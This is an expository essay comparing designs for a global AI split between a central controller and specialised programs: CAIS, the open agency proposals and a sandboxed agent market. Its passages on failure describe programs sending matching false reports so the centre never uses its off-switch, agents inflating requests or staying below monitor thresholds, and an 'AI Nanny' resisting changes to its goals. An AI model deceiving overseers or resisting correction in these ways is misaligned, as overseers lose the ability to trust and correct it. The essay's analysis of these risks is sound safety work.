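# Partially decentralised global AI: balancing a central controller against semi-autonomous specialised programs

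## What is a partially decentralised global AI?

A partially decentralised global AI is an AI system that operates worldwide and divides its decisions between a central controller (the centre) and many specialised programs. The centre monitors the whole system, sets common goals or rules, and coordinates the programs. Each program handles one kind of task or one region and reports to the centre. The programs are semi-autonomous, meaning they decide some matters without the centre's approval, within limits set by the centre or some higher rule. Nobody has built such a system at global scale, and the idea has no single founding text. It draws on AI safety, control engineering, the economics of organisation and constitutional theory, and more recently on experiments with teams of AI agents.

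A partially decentralised global AI might manage the world's power grids, freight and vaccine supply through specialised programs. A grid program keeps electricity supply equal to demand, a freight program assigns cargo to ships and trains, and a vaccine program decides how many doses each region receives. A central controller sets priorities for the programs but leaves this work to them. It might decide that hospitals come before factories when power runs short, and that vaccines go first through a congested port. The programs also depend on one another. Vaccines spoil without refrigeration, refrigeration needs power, and the grid needs spare parts that arrive by ship. In *Heterarchies*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that when two agents need each other's skills, neither can be "on top". A controller above both can settle their conflicts, but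 they still have to deal with each other directly.

Real power grids already divide authority in roughly this way. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls. According to the *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, governors on the generators react at once using only local measurements, and a centralised control system corrects the imbalance afterwards. EE Power's *Frequency Control in a Power System* gives typical response times of 15 to 30 seconds for the first level, 200 seconds for the second, and 15 minutes for a third, which acts only when the grid operator requests it. If the first response needed central approval, it would often come too late.

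Control engineers worked out the general form of this arrangement decades ago. IEEE's overview *Multilevel systems* traces the theory to a 1970 book by Mihajlo Mesarovic, D. Macko and Yasuhiko Takahara. Findeisen (1978), in *Hierarchical Control Systems*, gives the closest thing to a classical definition, in which a hierarchical system has several decision units and only some of them act directly on the process under control. The higher units may set tasks for the lower ones and coordinate them, but "they do not override their decisions". Findeisen held that the same principles apply to computers and to human decision-makers, as long as the humans decide on the same rational grounds.

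Findeisen divides the work because any one decision-maker has limited capacity, sending information takes resources, the information arrives late or distorted, and local units can respond faster than a remote one. The system may also survive the breakdown of a single unit. Findeisen keeps a coordinator because purely local control can perform badly when the parts interact strongly, as grids and freight do. The ban on overrides is stricter than most people would want for a global AI, which might allow them only in emergencies. The programs' independence would then depend on who can declare an emergency.

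### Between one AI and many

At one extreme, a single AI decides everything, down to the route of each lorry. People often call this a singleton, but the term is broader. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine.

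Bostrom added that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many kinds of independent agents with goals of their own. The term refers to the highest level of authority, however much or little that level decides. A partially decentralised global AI can therefore be a singleton. The grid, freight and vaccine system would be one if its centre could defeat any challenge from the system's own programs or from human governments, even if the centre never chose a shipping route.

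Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, especially arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. The case against is that everything would depend on one power. Today a badly run state may fall behind its rivals or lose its people to emigration, and its neighbours offer a model for reform. None of that would help inside a bad singleton. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this hazard. That is already an argument for partial decentralisation, but a fragile one, because the singleton could later choose to end that variety.

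At the other extreme there are many independent AIs and no centre. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds technology research, describes the dangers of both extremes. With many AIs, more actors get hold of dangerous technology, any of them may attempt a takeover, and all of them can end up worse off when each pursues its own interest. For example, separately owned grid and freight AIs might bid against each other for the same diesel in a shortage while the vaccines warmed up. With a single central AI, the wrong values may become permanent, one failure can bring down everything, and ruthless competitors are more likely to win control of it. The essay concedes that these risks are hard to weigh against each other and argues only that the decentralised scenarios deserve more attention. The intermediate cases it mentions, such as a few governments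 each running a national AI project, vary the number of owners, whereas partial decentralisation here means splitting authority inside one system.

### Goals, decisions and resources

A system can be centralised in one respect and decentralised in another. At least three things can vary: who sets the goals, who makes the decisions, and who controls the resources, including the power to switch parts off.

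| | Central | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The centre ranks hospitals above factories everywhere | Each region sets its own ranking |
| Decisions | The centre picks the route of every ship | The freight program picks routes within a budget |
| Resources and the off-switch | The centre owns the computers and can shut down any program | Local utilities and ports own the computers, and the centre cannot cut them off |

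The combinations matter more than any single row. If the freight program chooses every route but the centre can shut it down at will, the program is free only as long as the centre allows it. The centre could also set all the goals, but it would struggle to enforce them if the programs controlled all the ships, computers and switches.

Governments have long experience with the same problem. In their World Bank guide *An Introduction to Decentralization, Multi-Level Governance and Intergovernmental Relations*, Boex, Williamson and Yilmaz (2021) distinguish political, administrative and fiscal decentralisation, which correspond roughly to goals, decisions and resources. They argue that the three need to be in balance, because a local government with plenty of money but little political or administrative authority is unlikely to deliver better services. They also distinguish delegation, in which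 the centre hands functions to semi-autonomous bodies that ultimately still answer to it, from devolution, in which it hands them to local governments, usually elected ones. The specialised programs most closely resemble the semi-autonomous bodies in delegation.

Boex and colleagues draw a further distinction that may matter more for AI than the others. In a federal country, the constitution protects some local powers that the national government cannot remove alone. The equivalent for a global AI would be a limit on the centre that the centre cannot remove. Without one, the centre could end the division of authority at any time.

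An AI can run in a hundred data centres on five continents and still be fully centralised, if every copy carries out the choices of one decision-maker. In *What Does Decentralization Really Mean* (2017), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, distinguishes between how many machines make up a system and how many people or organisations control those machines. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages on servers close to their users, have many machines but one controlling company. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes a similar arrangement in government, called deconcentration, in which a central government moves functions to regional branch offices but keeps overall control.

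Spreading the machines out protects against a fire or a local power cut, but it gives less protection than the number of machines suggests. Buterin gives the example of four jet engines from the same factory, all with the same fault. A hundred copies of one AI model may likewise share a flaw and fail together. A system is partly decentralised when its specialised programs have some decision authority, meaning the right to make a decision and have it carried out. The vaccine program has this authority if it can send ten thousand doses to one province instead of another without the centre's approval.

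### From the society of mind to a net of AIs

The idea that intelligence might work like an organisation predates worries about global AI. In 1962 the AI researcher Allen Newell wrote that a problem solver should be "a single personality" wandering over its goals like an explorer. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) recounts how Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert came to doubt this while building a robot that copied structures of children's blocks. No single method worked. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

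This led to the theory that a mind is a society of small processes called agents. Minsky wrote in the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* that each agent is mindless by itself, and that intelligence comes from joining them in the right ways. An earlier paper that Singh quotes calls the agents "partially autonomous" and compares the whole to a human administration, with large divisions for language, long-range planning and so on. MIT's *Glossary of Terms*, a collection of Minsky's definitions, also includes a supervisor called the B-brain. It is a part of the brain connected only to other parts of the same brain, and it can supervise them without understanding their work. Similarly, a centre for the world's grids would not need to know how to balance a grid to notice that the grid program keeps reversing its own decisions.

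The analogy is limited. Minsky's agents are about the size of a subroutine, and few people had tried to implement much of the theory when Singh was writing. The theory also concerned a single mind, so it did not cover who should control a global system.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that would keep dangerous technology in check while people worked out how to safely create something far more intelligent. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a massive force of robots. Its built-in goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threatened its mission, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose. It would resist changes to its goals, and within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent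 AI.

This is close to the fully central extreme, and most of the objections Goertzel answered are to a strong centre. One was that the Nanny might turn into a dictator. Goertzel replied that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. Another was that nobody can specify such goals precisely, and that the Nanny would then refuse correction. Goertzel conceded that this was a tough problem without a perfect solution, and relied on giving the Nanny a further goal of staying open-minded about possible misreadings. A third was that people might discover a fatal flaw only after switching the Nanny on, and Goertzel's whole reply was "Oops." The promise to step down has the same weakness, because it is one of the Nanny's own goals and nobody outside could enforce it.

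Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, put the Nanny into a wider classification. A local solution makes one AI safe, while a global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They sorted the global solutions into four groups, largely by how many AIs there would be:

- No AI: a ban or some other barrier prevents advanced AI.
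- One AI: the first superintelligent AI, or a Nanny, prevents the creation of dangerous rivals.
- A net of AIs: many AIs balance and police one another.
- Humans inside AI: people become part of the system, for instance through brain implants or simulations of human minds.

A coordinated but partly independent system straddles the second group, "one AI", and the third, "many AIs". Under "one AI", Turchin and colleagues list four levels of Nanny, from a surveillance network with little intelligence to Goertzel's superhuman version. The third level is an "AI police" made of many narrow AIs. The same group includes AI services, Eric Drexler's proposal for AI organised as many bounded, task-focused systems. Under "many AIs", they describe a "multipolar singleton", in which superhuman AIs with different values achieve global coordination through constant negotiation and trade. The AI police is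 closer to the grid, freight and vaccine system, because its parts serve a common purpose rather than separate goals. The division of authority is a better guide to which group a system belongs to than the number of AIs, since a centre with three programs can be counted as one AI or four depending on where one draws the boundary.

### Two ways to lose the balance

Turchin and colleagues left open the main question about a net of AIs, which is whether it would be stable, collapse into war between the AIs, or become a dictatorship of one AI. A version of the same question applies to a system with a centre.

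The centre might gradually take over the programs' decisions. Suppose that in a severe heatwave it takes over electricity rationing for a week. This works, and because another heatwave is coming, the centre keeps control of rationing. Rationing goes better if the centre also sets the freight timetable, so it takes that over too. After enough such steps, the programs only calculate what the centre tells them to. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton must have the habits of large bureaucracies, including their tendency to expand their own powers, and Goertzel makes a similar point about corruption. Both points are reasonable, but the centre could take over these decisions without wanting power, as long as each takeover served the goals it already had. The programs' loss of autonomy may also be hard to reverse. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security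 technology could be stable forever.

The opposite failure starts with the programs, which may stop working as one system. If the freight program's measure of success is tonnage delivered, it may put bulk cargo ahead of vaccines regardless of how the centre ranks them, and the vaccine program may start hoarding refrigerated containers in response. Minsky thought something like this happens inside a mind. Under the principle of non-compromise, as given in MIT's glossary, the longer an agent's subordinates remain in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its competitors, until others take control. Alternatively, the programs may revolt by cooperating against the centre. For example, they could send it matching false reports so that it never has an apparent reason to use the off-switch. A revolt might not leave the system decentralised, because the strongest program could take the centre's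 place.

Protecting against one failure tends to make the other more likely. An off-switch on every program makes it harder for the programs to revolt but easier for the centre to absorb them. Revolt becomes easier and absorption harder if the ports and utilities own the computers and the centre cannot cut them off.

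## Which designs have been proposed?

A design for dividing authority between a central controller and specialised programs has to specify who sets the goals, who makes the plans, who chooses between plans, who acts and who checks the results. It should also specify what the controller cannot do, though most proposals are vaguer about that. Four proposals are detailed enough to compare. The engineer Eric Drexler wrote two of them, a third is close to his ideas, and the most recent comes from Google DeepMind.

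### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected superhuman ability to come from a growing collection of AI services, and argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, and some would build new services. Once the collection could do almost any task, or learn to do it, it would amount to general intelligence, even though no single agent in it had to be general. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services.

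In Drexler's model, broad services coordinate narrower ones, much as a firm coordinates its staff. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and salespeople. They can learn their trades separately because the trades overlap little, and whoever coordinates them needs only a fraction of what each of them knows. Drexler argued that AI would divide into specialised services for the same reasons. A single opaque system doing all this work would contain the same divisions, but they would be harder to see.

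Drexler's most striking evidence was a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few "experts" picked from thousands of small networks. The networks all started with the same structure, but during training they came to specialise in different points of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them specialities. But this happened inside one model with one owner, so it is weak evidence about separate programs that run power grids or shipping.

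A coordinator also has to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers) in a shared space, trained so that each service lies close to the tasks it does well. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, *t*·*s* / (|*t*||*s*|), which equals 1 when the task vector *t* and the service vector *s* point the same way and is usually near 0 for unrelated vectors with many dimensions. A request to ship refrigerated medicine would land near the freight program and far from the grid program. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a service that builds new ones. One search algorithm that Drexler cited finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

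A centre of this kind decides which program gets each task and leaves the rest to that program. This still gives the centre power, since it can effectively switch a program off by never giving it work.

In Drexler's model, people set the goals, with help from AI that predicts what people would approve of. Some services propose plans and others criticise them. Drexler expected people to keep making the strategic decisions, because competition gives them little reason to hand those over. A coordinating service is limited by what it lacks, such as the specialists' skills and information it never received, rather than by a list of prohibited actions.

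### Does a system of services amount to one agent?

Drexler's most disputed claim is that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent that maximises a utility function. Such an agent scores every possible outcome and takes the action with the highest expected score. Many AI safety researchers worry that a very capable one would seek power and resist correction, because both help with almost any large goal. If every group of rational AIs were equivalent to one such agent, splitting an AI into separate programs would not reduce this risk.

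The argument for equivalence usually starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, there is some function *u* such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value of *u*. Drexler answered that this is a very weak constraint. An agent that does nothing satisfies it, and so does an agent that acts only once, because a single choice can't conflict with another. A superhuman translator can satisfy it without pursuing anything beyond the text in front of it. Drexler also argued that greater intelligence need not broaden an agent's goal. He relied on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no restriction on what it wants. Even a very intelligent agent could therefore have a goal that ends within an hour.

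A group of programs can also have inconsistent preferences even when each program's own preferences are consistent. To adapt an old example from voting theory, suppose the grid, freight and vaccine programs vote on three plans for dealing with a closed port. The grid program ranks them A, B, C; the freight program ranks them B, C, A; and the vaccine program ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three programs then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can describe the majority's preferences, because it would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A). Drexler made the more general point that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of different agents, and that rational agents can end up with an outcome that they all like less than some alternative. In practice, someone who deals with several services can also take a question to a competitor, which isn't possible with a single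 agent.

These arguments establish that a system of services need not be one agent, but Drexler admitted that it might still become one. People could deliberately assemble services into an agent, or one could emerge by accident under competitive pressure, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of AI agents to corporations, whose aims can differ from those of their members.

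A centre makes such an outcome more likely. In the port example, the circle disappears once a centre picks the plan. If the centre always picks by the same standard, the centre's own utility function describes the system's choices. Drexler's argument therefore applies better to a loose market of services than to a system with a strong centre. Only its point about scope still holds for the second, since even a strong centre could have narrow goals with a time limit.

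Other critics doubt that safe services would be useful enough. In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares similarly objected that the separated AIs will either lack what is central to intelligence or include one general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem.

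Drexler hoped that even very capable services would be manageable if they had bounded tasks and rivals to check them. That hope depends on Drexler's separate argument that collusion between services is fragile. The dilemma seems to me too broad to apply to a vaccine program, which can be very good at allocating doses without being able to do much else. It has more force for the coordinator, whose job requires some understanding of everything.

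Events since 2019 have also undercut part of the forecast. Drexler thought it would be surprising if any one network architecture were best for playing Go, identifying faces and translating French. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. Companies still divide the labour by adapting these models to particular tasks, but they often use the same model for many tasks.

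### The Open Agency Model

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) proposes dividing the work by role instead of by skill. People state a goal, and generative models, which produce varied outputs in response to prompts, draw up many different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Independent monitors track the results, and the plan changes if the results are poor.

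Drexler contrasted this design with a unitary agent, a single system that holds a goal, makes a plan and acts on it. Such an agent may defend its goal against change and keep its plans secret. A planner that receives its goal as a prompt has less to defend, because the next prompt can contain a different goal. It also has to describe its plan clearly enough for other systems to carry it out, which usually makes the plan easier for people to read. Critics can reject any plan that is badly explained.

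Suppose a storm closes a port just before ships were due to land 200,000 doses of vaccine, and the refrigerated containers can keep the doses cold for five more days. Under the Open Agency Model, the response might go as follows:

1. Health officials set the goal: deliver the doses before they spoil, let no hospital run out, and stay within a fixed budget.
2. Several planners respond. One sends the ships to a port further north and the doses on by lorry. Another flies out a third of the doses and accepts the loss of some others. A third shares out the stock already on land until the port reopens.
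3. Critics look for faults. One finds that the northern port has too few power sockets for refrigerated containers, and another that the third plan leaves two islands without vaccine.
4. The officials choose the northern port, on condition that the grid program supplies extra power there.
5. The freight program books berths and lorries up to a spending limit, and the vaccine program changes the delivery lists.
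6. A separate monitor reads the containers' temperature records. If a convoy falls behind, it reports this and the planners start again.

The freight program can choose its lorries and roads, but it cannot decide to stop serving the islands. The planner that proposed the northern port cannot book berths. The main limit on the centre in this model is that the parts of the system that carry out plans neither make the plans nor judge the results.

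All this takes time. Drexler partly acknowledged this by leaving narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving, to unitary agents. Five days is long enough to argue about ports, but a single fast program would still balance a power grid. One reader of the essay doubted that an open agency could respond quickly enough to a hostile AI. Another replied that AI could also do the evaluating, using models of people's preferences and perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computation. That would solve the speed problem, but people would no longer make the choice in step 4.

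The first reader also argued that the system could go wrong even if each part were mostly sound, because every part is under strong pressure to win a larger budget. The freight program might always ask for 20 per cent more lorries than it needs, and planners might learn that generous plans are approved more easily. The reply was that every deception leaves a record, and that people would stop using a model they caught deceiving them. That argument works for lies, but a padded request for lorries is hard to tell from a cautious one.

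Drexler said that the model describes roles and relationships, so one very capable AI could in principle fill all the roles. This answers the complaint that services must be weak, but it also weakens the checks. If the planner, the critic and the monitor are copies of one model, they may all overlook the missing power sockets. Drexler called for diverse and independent critics, but copies are cheaper, so someone would have to insist on that diversity.

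### The Open Agency Architecture

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, worked out a more ambitious and more centralised version of the same idea. In December 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, described a system meant to end the period in which advanced AI threatens catastrophe, without creating worse dangers itself. It keeps three activities apart: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. The process runs roughly like this:

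1. AI services called modellers build a formal model of the world, which people review much as programmers review code.
2. Other services, called elicitors, help the people affected to state what they want in the language of that model.
3. A planning system searches for policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation, while a simulator looks for ways each policy could go wrong.
4. A bargaining program works out how good each policy is for each party and selects a compromise that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.
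5. Representatives of the parties review the compromise and vote on whether to use it.
6. The approved top-level policy runs the system, and hands detailed work to programs that each exist for a short time and a narrow task.

The simulator is deliberately pessimistic. Nobody knows exactly which model of the world is right, so it uses a whole set of them, *C*, and judges a policy by the worst case in the set. In simplified form, a policy π passes only if

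min over *P* in *C* of *P*(safe | π) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the risk that people have agreed to accept. Suppose three weather models put the chance that the northern port stays open at 99, 97 and 80 per cent. A plan that relies on the port has to count on 80 per cent, and it fails if the officials require 95.

The programs have less freedom here than in Drexler's designs. The top-level policy determines each program's reward function, the measure of success it works towards. A freight program, for example, might exist for only an afternoon, to route lorries. The centre is also more strictly limited than in Drexler's designs. It cannot adopt a policy that failed the safety check or lost the vote, and its mandate expires. But Davidad suggested that the mandate might last decades, which is a long time for one policy to set every program's rewards.

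Davidad named four assumptions behind the plan. People must be able to understand a world-model accurate enough for the job. A list of conditions that people can understand must be enough to rule out catastrophe. Automatic checking must become practical soon enough for developers to adopt it. And time limits must prevent the system from locking in its own power. Davidad thought all four plausible and expected any failure to show up before launch, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems too confident about the first two. If the model omits something dangerous and its reviewers miss it, the policy will pass every check, because the checks only test the policy against the model.

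One commenter on the plan said that finding such a policy is nearly the whole task of building and aligning a general AI, and that a capable planner would tend to exploit any gap in the safety conditions. Soares made the same objection to AI services, but here it applies to a single component. The same commenter thought a small example should be possible if the method works, and reported that davidad agreed. Another commenter called the plan far too ambitious and wanted to start with simulated worlds much simpler than our own.

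In March 2024 davidad described the draft as largely outdated and pointed to its successor, the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA. *Open Agency Architecture*, a wiki page by Lakin, Leventov and niplav last updated in April 2024, also refers readers to that programme for the current version.

### A market of agents

The open agency designs assume that somebody sets out to build the system. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what happens if nobody does. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that are each less than general. They give the example of a financial report that no agent in the network could produce alone. One agent splits up the job, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures,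 a fourth runs the calculations, and the first then writes the summary.

The economic argument for the hypothesis is that a top model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software to direct work between them. Shared communication standards then let agents find and use one another's services. General ability might build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the agent that splits tasks and assigns the parts. It might also arise without an orchestrator if agents borrow skills directly from each other. Because it may be unclear when general ability has arrived, Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for stable clusters of agents that regularly solve problems beyond any one member.

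Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. According to the paper, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours, but the strongest models in late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single general system therefore now looks like a stronger alternative to a patchwork of specialists. The cost argument for the patchwork still holds as long as specialists stay cheaper.

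To make a patchwork safe, Tomašev and colleagues would put the agents in a sandboxed market, a controlled environment where they trade services under set rules. They propose four layers of defence:

- **Market design.** Every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner and a registered role that limits what it can access. Agents that take on risky work may have to post a bond, which they lose if they behave maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity becomes dangerous.
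- **Safety of each agent.** An agent has to meet standards before it can enter, such as resisting manipulation and stopping on command. Overseers must also be able to stop any work it has passed on to others.
- **Monitoring.** People and automated systems watch the whole network. They keep some of the warning thresholds secret, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them.
- **Regulation.** Outside the market there are liability laws, insurance, international standards and measures to stop any group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

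The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four missed one attack in ten, independently of the others, only one attack in 10,000 would get past them all. If they all had the same weakness, as many as one in ten could get through.

In this market, the vaccine program instead responds to the port closure by posting a contract to deliver 200,000 doses by a deadline without letting them warm up. Certified freight agents bid for it and may hire other agents to find lorries and cold storage. The winner puts down a bond, and an independent AI judge checks the temperature records before payment. If bids for refrigerated containers jump, a circuit breaker slows the trading. The route results from many separate deals, so nobody has to compare complete plans.

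This could be faster than the Open Agency Model and could use local knowledge that no planner has. But no official sees the whole plan in advance, so the two islands may go unnoticed. If a wealthy region bids more for the lorries, it gets its vaccine first, unless the centre has written its priorities into the market's rules. Tomašev and colleagues would make agents pay for harming others and reward them for keeping to safety standards, but whoever writes the rules would have to anticipate the shortage.

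Insulation is the hardest part of the design. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, uses "permeability" to mean how much events inside the sandbox affect the outside world, and vice versa. A sealed market would be safest, but it could not move any vaccine. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let a dangerous system out. They recommend a few monitored channels, with human approval before agents' outputs affect real systems, but concede that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people giving approval. If rerouting the vaccine took 3,000 orders and an official spent two minutes on each, the approvals would take 100 hours, most of the five days.

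Tomašev and colleagues argue that a multi-agent system may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside one model. This helps only if regulators can understand the transactions, and the researchers acknowledge that when thousands of agents are involved in one delivery, it may be very hard to establish which of them caused a failure.

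Even this market needs a centre to keep the register of identities, run the monitors and operate the circuit breakers. The centre can stop work, though it does not assign it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture this infrastructure for their own ends. Other papers have started to build on the hypothesis, including *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which incorporates it into a separation-of-powers design.

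A much looser proposal appeared as a question on an online forum. In it, a superintelligence sits above an ecology of specialised superintelligences and coordinates them for the stability of the whole and the wellbeing of the individual agents. The analogy is with plankton, many species of which live side by side on a few resources although theory predicts that the best competitor should eliminate the rest. The proposal is close to a partially decentralised global AI in outline, but it leaves open who would give the coordinator its goals or restrain it, and how the coordinator would treat people, who are not among the agents whose wellbeing it is supposed to protect.

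### Architectures and forecasts

The patchwork hypothesis is a forecast, and the sandboxed market is an architecture for the world it predicts. The two open agency proposals are also architectures, and they could be good designs even if nobody adopts them. The forum proposal is a speculative scenario, too incomplete to be a forecast or an architecture.

Drexler presented Comprehensive AI Services both as a description of where AI was already going and as advice to continue that way. He thought it fortunate that the two agreed, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures do not slow them down. If the forecast is wrong, the advice could still be right, but following it would mean giving up something that competitors are building.

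| | AI services | Open Agency Model | Open Agency Architecture | Sandboxed agent market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of proposal | Forecast and architecture | Architecture | Architecture | Architecture based on a forecast |
| Who sets goals | People, for each task | People, through prompts | The parties affected, with AI help | Agents' owners, within market rules |
| Who plans | Planning services | Several competing planners | A planning system using a checked world-model | Each agent or group of agents |
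| Who chooses | People, for strategic decisions | People, with advice from critics | A bargaining program, then a vote | Buyers and sellers |
| Who acts | Specialised services | Separate agents with budgets | A top-level policy and short-lived programs | Registered agents |
| Who checks | Rival services and people | Independent monitors | A pessimistic simulator and human reviewers | AI judges, monitors and regulators |
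| Limits on the centre | Lacks the specialists' skills and information | Cannot carry out its own plans | Cannot use an unapproved policy or outlast its mandate | Does not assign work, though it can stop it |

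## What is lost if the centre decides everything, or nothing?

Every design compared above has some kind of centre, but none lets the centre decide everything. The arguments against both extremes are older than AI. Economists and control theorists worked out most of what a system loses when the centre makes every decision. Researchers studying traffic, and teams whose members see different things, have explained what is lost when nobody coordinates.

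### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a fully planned economy could not work out how best to use its resources. Machines and raw materials would have no prices without markets for them, so a planner with 1,000 tonnes of steel could not tell whether it would be more useful as railway track or as refrigerators.

Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planner's difficulty starts with getting the facts. If one mind knew every available resource and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. But this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, in fragments that are incomplete and often contradict each other. Hayek was thinking mainly of passing local facts, such as a machine that stands idle half the day or a cargo ship about to leave half empty, and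 less of scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts may know best. Statistics lose these local facts because they lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The facts also go out of date. Hayek held that economic problems arise only when something changes, so much depends on how quickly somebody can act on the news.

Hayek concluded that such decisions should fall to the "man on the spot". That person still needs some news from elsewhere, and prices supply it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise, though few of them know why.

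A global AI would meet the same problem at a port where the cold store has a faulty door seal. The dock staff know this, so they load vaccines early in the morning, before the heat. A centre whose records show only "cold storage, 4,000 pallets" could schedule a vaccine delivery for the afternoon, and the heat would spoil it.

Hayek's argument does not straightforwardly support partial decentralisation, however. The essay mentions a halfway house between central planning and competition, in which the planner delegates to organised industries, but Hayek equated this with monopoly and remarked that few people like it when they see it. A system with one grid program, one freight program and one vaccine program looks much like that halfway house. Its freight program has no rival that might find a cheaper route, and it may have little more information about conditions at the docks than the centre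 has. Hayek's argument would require the freight program to pass many decisions further down.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had answered an earlier version of the argument in the 1930s. He said that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them when there were shortages and lowering them when there were surpluses, until it reached the prices a market would have found. Some thirty years later he thought the answer was even simpler, because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He saw the market as a kind of computer too, but a slow one that tended to overshoot. He accepted, though, that some economies might be too complex for any machine.

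This is a good reply to the objection that the sums are too hard, but it leaves largely unexplained where the numbers in the equations come from. Murat Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, separates these two problems and calls them computation and input. Ova concedes a good deal on computation. Take a plan with ten billion variables, one for each combination of product, place, date and contingency, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the work grows as the 3.5th power of the number of variables, as older theory allowed, one solution takes 10¹⁷ seconds, or about three billion years. With the best bound that Ova cites, an exponent of about 2.37, it takes six days. With the same exponent, a plan with the roughly twelve million items that the Soviet planning agency handled each year would take less than a tenth of a second.

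Real plans are harder to compute than this because some quantities, such as the number of power stations, must be whole numbers. That makes the exact problem NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Ova points out that markets also only approximate the optimum. A planner could do the same, so computational difficulty is no longer a strong reason to reject central planning.

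Getting accurate input is the harder problem. If regions get more vaccine by reporting more need, and lose nothing by doing so, every region has a reason to exaggerate. A centre can discourage this by making regions give something up for large requests, but Ova argues that this reinvents prices. People may also be unable to report their preferences accurately, because they find out what they would give up for something only when they have to choose.

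### Variety and delay

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) derived a limit on control, which he presented as a game played on a table with nine rows and three columns. One player, representing disturbances, picks a row. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where the two meet is the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible. No column contains the same entry twice, so always picking the same column allows nine different outcomes. By switching columns, the regulator can get the same outcome in at most three rows, one per column, which leaves at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes.

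Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Let *V*(D), *V*(R) and *V*(O) be the logarithms of the numbers of possible disturbances, responses and outcomes. Then

*V*(O) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R).

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. The version in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, *K*, for buffering, which means anything that absorbs disturbances without a decision, such as insulation or a reserve stock:

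*V*(O) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R) − *K*.

Suppose 512 kinds of disturbance (9 bits of variety) can hit the vaccine supply, and the centre has 8 standard responses (3 bits). At least 6 bits of variety remain, so the supply can end up in at least 64 different conditions. Reserve stocks that absorb 2 bits would lower that minimum to 16.

A regulator also cannot respond to something it has no information about, so its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they transmit 576,000 bits a day, about 6 per cent of the ten million needed for complete regulation. The general can also dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day,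 so better intelligence alone would not make complete regulation possible.

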